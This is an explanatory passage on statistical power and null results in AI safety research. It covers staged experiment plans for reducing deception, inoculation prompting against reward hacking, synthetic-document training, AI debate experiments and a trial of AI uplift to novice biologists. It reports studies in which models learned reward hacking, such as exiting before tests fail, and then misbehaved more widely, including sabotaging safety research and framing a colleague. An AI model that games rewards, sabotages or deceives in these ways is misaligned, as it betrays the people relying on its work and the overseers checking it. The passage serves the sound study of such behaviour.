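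Another approach is to stop when the estimate is precise enough, whatever its value. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute that does this. In nine tests, the software cut the number of planned trials by 57% to 97%. When the estimated rate of a behaviour is below 1%, it treats the interval as five times wider than it is, to avoid stopping too early.

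### A staged plan for the running example

The following plan tests whether the training method, and not just one trained model, reduces deception. The researchers write down the whole plan before the first treated model exists.

1. The primary outcome is the deception rate on 500 prompts per run, and the smallest worthwhile effect is a five-point fall.
2. In a pilot, the researcher trains five untreated models to estimate the variation between runs. Suppose their rates have a standard deviation of 4.3 points, which includes the noise from 500 prompts. The plan is then 14 runs per arm, which gives 83% power.
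3. After seven runs per arm, the researcher drops the method if the treated models are, on average, no less deceptive than the untreated ones. There is no early stop for success, so the final threshold stays at 0.05.
4. After 14 runs per arm, the researcher drops the method if the upper end of the 90% interval for the reduction is below five points. Otherwise, the researcher continues with the method if the 95% interval is entirely above zero. Any other result is undecided.

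The pilot includes no treated models, so no one can use its few runs to guess the effect. If the noise is as expected, the final rule means dropping the method when the observed reduction is below 2.2 points and continuing when it is above 3.4. If the noise is much lower than expected, a result could meet the conditions for both dropping and continuing. The effect would then be real but too small, and the plan is to drop the method.

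| True effect of the method | Continue | Drop | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception falls by 5 points | 83% | 6% | 11% |
| Deception falls by 2.5 points | 31% | 45% | 24% |
| No change | 2% | 91% | 7% |

The chance of wrongly dropping a method that achieves the five-point fall is about 6%. The interim look, which has a standard error of 2.3 points, wrongly drops such a method 1.6% of the time. The final rule alone would drop it 5% of the time, and some experiments would fail both tests. If the method does nothing, the interim look ends half of all experiments and reduces the average from 28 runs to 21. A rule that stopped when conditional power under the current trend was below 20% would end the experiment at any reduction smaller than 2.2 points. At the interim look alone, it would wrongly drop a method that achieves the five-point fall 12% of the time.

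The researcher can also use the interim look to check the pilot's estimate of the variation, since five runs give a rough estimate of their own. If the standard deviation turns out to be six points, 14 runs per arm give only 56% power. The researcher then has to decide whether the answer is worth 24 runs per arm.

### Dropping a method without showing that it fails

A team can sometimes reasonably abandon a method after a small, inconclusive experiment. Suppose a team thought a method had a 20% chance of cutting deception by five points, trained three models per arm, and saw a one-point reduction. The 95% interval for the reduction runs from about −9 to +11 points, so the experiment has shown very little. The likelihood ratio for a five-point reduction against no effect is 0.55, which lowers the team's belief only to 12%.

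The staged plan would now take about 22 more runs on average. The chance that the method works and the plan detects it is 0.12 × 0.83, or 10%. The team should therefore continue only if a working method is worth more than about 220 training runs to them and they have no more promising idea to test with the same runs.

That is a budget decision, and the team can make it without believing that the method fails. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who developed much of the theory of hypothesis testing, described tests in 1933 as "rules to govern our behaviour", which did not require knowing whether each hypothesis was true. Claiming that the method does not work requires much better evidence, such as an interval that excludes every worthwhile benefit. Another team with cheaper training runs, or with more to gain from reducing deception, might be right to continue, and a published claim of failure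 would mislead it. The first team can report its estimate and interval, and say that it stopped because of the cost.

An experiment can still be worth finishing, though, when a null result looks likely. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues give the example of drugs that doctors widely used to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. Only strong evidence from a large trial could convince doctors that the drugs were harmful. If developers already rely on a safeguard, an experiment that looks likely to find no benefit may be worth completing for the same reason.

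## Null results in safety research, read again

To judge a published null result, a reader needs to know what the researchers compared, how many independent units they had, what effect they could have detected, what they concluded and what later work found. Papers rarely give all of this, but readers can often work out the rest from the published counts and rates.

### Inoculation prompting with one run and with five

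Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the task, for example by making a program exit before any test can fail. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to reward hack on coding tasks also began to misbehave elsewhere, including by sabotaging safety research. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the most reliable remedy the Anthropic team tried was inoculation prompting, in this case telling the model during training that exploiting flawed tests was acceptable.

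Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), a team at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the experiments with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained the small model Olmo-7B six times, each time with a different prompt, two of which permitted or encouraged hacking. The model learned to hack in all six runs. On the two evaluations that showed the most misalignment, the highest rates came from runs with inoculation prompts. The team described this result as less clear than Anthropic's, and agreed with a reader's comment that low misalignment rates and wide error bars made it hard to conclude much.

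They were right to be cautious, because each prompt had only one run. Even if we group the two permissive prompts into one arm and the other four into another, there are only 15 ways to assign the labels, so a permutation test can't give a p-value below 1/15, or about 0.067.

Other results in the same study show how much a single run can mislead. In one evaluation, the model has a chance to frame a human colleague for breaking financial rules. A comparable Olmo-7B model trained without inoculation did so in 18% of tests, so even a perfect inoculation prompt could have lowered the rate by only 18 points. Elsewhere in the study, runs that differed only in their random seed varied by more than that, with rates of 65% and 39% in one pair and 44% and 71% in another. Seeds probably matter less when the rate is low, but a low rate also leaves little room for improvement, as on the other main evaluation,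 where the comparable model misbehaved in only 2% of tests.

Jose and Stastny later trained five models per condition and found that inoculation prompting worked. The inoculated models still learned to hack, but they scored about as low on misalignment as models that had never learned to. Without inoculation, the five hacking models scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined measure of misalignment. That range suggests a standard deviation between runs of about 0.05. If so, five runs per condition give 80% power to detect a difference of about 0.10. The paper's permutation tests cover other comparisons, so readers have to judge this one from the averages and the individual runs.

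It is tempting to conclude that the first team missed the effect because it had too few runs, but the two experiments differed in other ways too:

| | Golechha and colleagues | Jose and Stastny |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Olmo, 7 billion parameters | Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters |
| Runs | 1 per prompt | 5 per condition |
| Training tasks | Programming problems with three known exploits | 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and two known exploits |
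| Measures of misalignment | Six evaluations, with a judge that flagged only clear ill intent | Two of the same scenarios and eight scores from an automated audit |

Golechha and colleagues also used a training penalty that keeps a model close to its original behaviour, and later found signs that removing it produces more misalignment. Reward hacking did not consistently lead to wider misalignment in their experiments, so inoculation often had little to prevent. Inoculation prompting may work less well on small models, or it may have worked on Olmo-7B without the experiment detecting it. Several more runs per prompt on the same model would help decide between these explanations.

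Jose and Stastny write that the earlier team reported "no measurable benefit" from inoculation "on the models they tested". This describes the measurements fairly but omits that the experiment used one model and one run per prompt. A reader who sees only that sentence could easily mistake an uninformative experiment for a failed replication.

### Synthetic documents that made a model worse

Inoculation prompting requires control over the prompts used in training. Jose and Stastny mainly asked whether developers could prepare a model to stay safe in later training that they did not control. They trained a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents, such as invented articles, that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. They then trained it on the exploitable coding tasks in four runs.

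The four resulting models scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, and the five hacking models trained without the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36. All four scored worse than all five, which gives the lowest p-value possible with so few runs, 1/126, or about 0.008. The published ranges imply that the average difference was between 0.08 and 0.23.

This result is much more informative than a null result would have been. With this much variation between runs, a null result centred on zero would have had a 95% interval of about ±0.13. The ordinary score was about 0.3, so the documents might still have cut misalignment by 40%, and other researchers would have had good reason to try again with more runs. The actual result makes even a small benefit implausible, because the data are hard to reconcile with no effect and even harder to reconcile with a benefit.

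Inoculation prompting worked in the same setup, so the misalignment was preventable and the evaluations could register an improvement. This makes an insensitive measure an unlikely explanation for the documents' failure. The documents also affected the model, which described reward hacking favourably after training on them, even when challenged. A second set of about 19,000 documents linked reward hacking to a particular style of ethical reasoning, and models trained on that set adopted the style after learning to hack. Document training can therefore influence what a model learns later, although the first set did not have the intended influence.

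The evidence that the documents caused harm has some weaknesses. The documents raised the model's misalignment score before it had learned to hack, mainly on one evaluation, so part of the gap was there from the start. Without that evaluation, the p-value rises to 0.016. The four runs also appear to share a single document-trained model. If so, they show how much the later training varies, but not how much the result would change with a new set of documents. Jose and Stastny limit their conclusion to the scale and kinds of documents they tested, and note that they used only one base model and one training environment.

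### Does debate help people find the truth?

In AI safety via debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less knowledgeable judge chooses between them. The idea is that lying convincingly should be harder than exposing a lie. Early experiments used human debaters as stand-ins for future AI systems.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, recruited 194 people to choose between two answers to questions about long stories, with 90 seconds for each question. Everyone could search the story. In some conditions they also saw extracts supporting each answer, or the extracts and a written argument for each answer. The table shows the percentage of correct choices, with the questions grouped by how the researchers had picked the wrong answer:

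| Why the researchers picked the wrong answer | Story only | Story and extracts | Story, extracts and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| It fooled hurried readers and was the best decoy according to careful ones | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| It fooled hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| It was the best decoy according to careful readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

The extracts helped, but adding the arguments did not. About half of the questions are in the first group, so overall accuracy was two to three points lower with the arguments added than with the extracts alone.

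This null result is informative because it makes a five-point benefit from the arguments implausible in this setup. The released data cover 1,472 questions, each judged by three people in each condition, for about 4,400 judgments per condition. Many of these judgments came from the same people or concerned the same stories, so they are not independent. Even if this clustering quadrupled the variance, the 95% interval for the effect of the arguments would run from about −6 to +1 points. The improvement from the extracts also shows that useful help could produce a measurable effect on this task.

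The interval applies only to one round of arguments that did not respond to each other, shown to hurried readers who could also search the text. Parrish and colleagues said their study was not strong evidence against debate in general and suggested that debate might need several rounds.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested that idea in a smaller experiment with counter-arguments and a five-minute limit, reported in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They used 16 judges who had done well in a pilot. Judges could decline to answer, and the researchers tried two payment schemes, one of which strongly rewarded declining when unsure. On the questions judges answered, accuracy after the counter-argument round was 78% with arguments and 81% without them under the first scheme, and 83% in both conditions under the second.

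The published statistics imply that the main analysis included 13 judges. If the effect of the arguments varied between judges with a standard deviation of ten points, which is a guess, 13 judges would give 80% power to detect an average effect of about eight points. The difference in accuracy was not significant, yet the paper concludes that for reading comprehension questions "debate is not a helpful format" and calls it potentially harmful, a stronger conclusion than the one drawn from the larger experiment.

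Michael, Mahdi and colleagues then found a benefit with a different design in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Their judges saw only the debaters' arguments and the passages the debaters chose to quote from the story. The judges could question the debaters and decide when to end the debate. They were right in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 "consultancies" (p = 0.04), in which a single adviser argued for an answer that was wrong half the time.

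This result is consistent with the earlier null results because the studies made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments help people who can already search the text, while Michael and colleagues asked whether two opposing advisers are better than one unreliable adviser. A judge with no other source of information has much more to gain from a second adviser.

The positive result is also uncertain. The 95% interval for the benefit runs from about 0 to 21 points. If the true benefit is ten points, an experiment of this size has only 46% power to detect it, and a significant estimate from such an experiment is likely to be too large. Only 19 people took part, many of them in several roles. When Michael and colleagues allowed for differences between judges, the p-value was 0.049.

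The same paper also reports "no difference between debate and consultancy" when the language model GPT-4 was the debater or adviser. Judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. The 95% interval for the benefit of debate runs from −15 to +10 percentage points, so it just includes a benefit as large as the one found with human debaters.

A significant result with human debaters and a non-significant one with GPT-4 do not establish that debate works better with human debaters. The two estimates differ by 12 points, but the standard error of that difference is 8.3 points, which gives p = 0.15. There may well be a real difference, because GPT-4 quoted much less useful evidence than people did and was poor at arguing for wrong answers.

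### Follow-up studies of debate

Later experiments with human judges have mostly been encouraging. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared 448 debate sessions with 448 consultancy sessions about COVID-19 and found that judges were more accurate after debates, whether they began with mainstream or sceptical views. If the sessions were independent, this design could detect a difference of about nine points. But each judge completed several sessions, so the debate arm had only about 50 judges and the consultancy arm about 70.

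Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* by giving each person only one session. Judges chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, read a debate between two copies of an AI model, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). In the consultancy arm, the change from 51.3% to 48.8% was not significant.

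The paper sums this up as "Debate improves accuracy, whereas consultancy does not". A direct comparison of the two arms is less conclusive. Based on the percentages, the debate arm had 92 judges and the consultancy arm had 80. Final accuracy was 8.9 points higher with debate, with a 95% interval from about −6 to +24. The debate judges also started ten points lower than the consultancy judges, so part of their larger gain may have occurred because their starting accuracy was low by chance.

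A second claim in the paper relies on a null result. Another group of 89 judges read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as the judges who answered the debated question. The interval for the difference between the groups ran from −15.0 to +13.3 points, and Carro and colleagues took this as a sign that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions.

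However, the debate judges had gained only 16 points, and the interval includes a 13-point advantage for them over the judges who answered a related question, so most of the benefit may not have carried over. The 58.4% accuracy was also not significantly above chance, with an interval from 49% to 67%. Carro and colleagues' power analysis before the experiment called for 200 participants, but it was for a different statistical test. Showing that the two groups' accuracies are within five points of each other would take about 1,670 judges per group.

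Whether debate helps may depend on what the judge already knows. Carro and colleagues describe the literature as mixed, with clearer benefits when the debaters have a source that the judge can't see. The early null results are still useful because they identify conditions in which debate adds little, but they can't show whether it works in others.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Safety researchers worry that AI could help people without training carry out dangerous biological work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether it helps novices with ordinary versions of such laboratory tasks. They randomly assigned 153 people to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The staff assessing the work did not know who had used AI. The preregistered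 primary outcome was completing a set of three tasks.

Five of the 76 people in the internet arm completed all three, and so did four of the 77 in the AI arm. This was far fewer than anyone had expected:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Difference (95% interval) | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed in the power calculation | 18.8% | 40.4% | +21.6 points | 2.15 |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% | +15.0 points | 2.25 |
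| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points (−10 to +7) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

Whether the trial ruled out the expected effect depends on whether the effect is measured as a difference or a ratio. The interval for the difference excludes both the 21.6 points in the plan and the 15 points in the forecast. But the interval for the ratio includes both expected ratios, so AI could still have more than doubled the completion rate. The ratio is more relevant if the concern is that AI will multiply the small number of people who can do such work, and the trial does not settle that concern.

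Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their trial was underpowered. They calculate that, given the internet arm's completion rate, the trial had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of completion and 73% power to detect a tripling. The AI arm did slightly worse than the internet arm, and the observed counts would lower a reader's belief in a doubling of the odds, as opposed to no effect, from 50% to about 30%, and in a tripling from 50% to about 14%. A new trial would need about 320 people per arm to have 80% power to detect a doubling of the 6.6% completion rate.

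The paper's summary states that AI "did not substantially increase novice completion of complex laboratory procedures". This accurately describes the observed rates, but it goes too far as a claim about the true effect if a doubling counts as substantial. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks in the trial estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This interval also includes everything from a moderate reduction to more than a doubling.

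Measuring partial progress avoids some of the problems of an outcome that hardly anyone achieves. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI arm had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These 21 differences are weaker evidence than they look, because the same people attempted the steps in sequence, so anyone who failed early also missed the later steps. A model that treated each person's progress as a single outcome gave probabilities of 81% to 96% that AI helped, depending on the task. This is suggestive evidence of a benefit that the primary outcome could easily have missed.

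AI's benefit was much clearer in tasks on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% (odds ratio 4.16, interval 2.63 to 6.87). In the laboratory trial, the odds ratio for completing all three tasks was 0.78, with a rough interval from 0.2 to 3.0. That interval excludes an effect as large as 4.16, and a direct comparison of the two odds ratios gives p = 0.02. The difference between the studies is therefore probably real, but they used different tasks and participants, so it can't be attributed to laboratory work alone. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, so its intervals don't apply to the much stronger models released since then.
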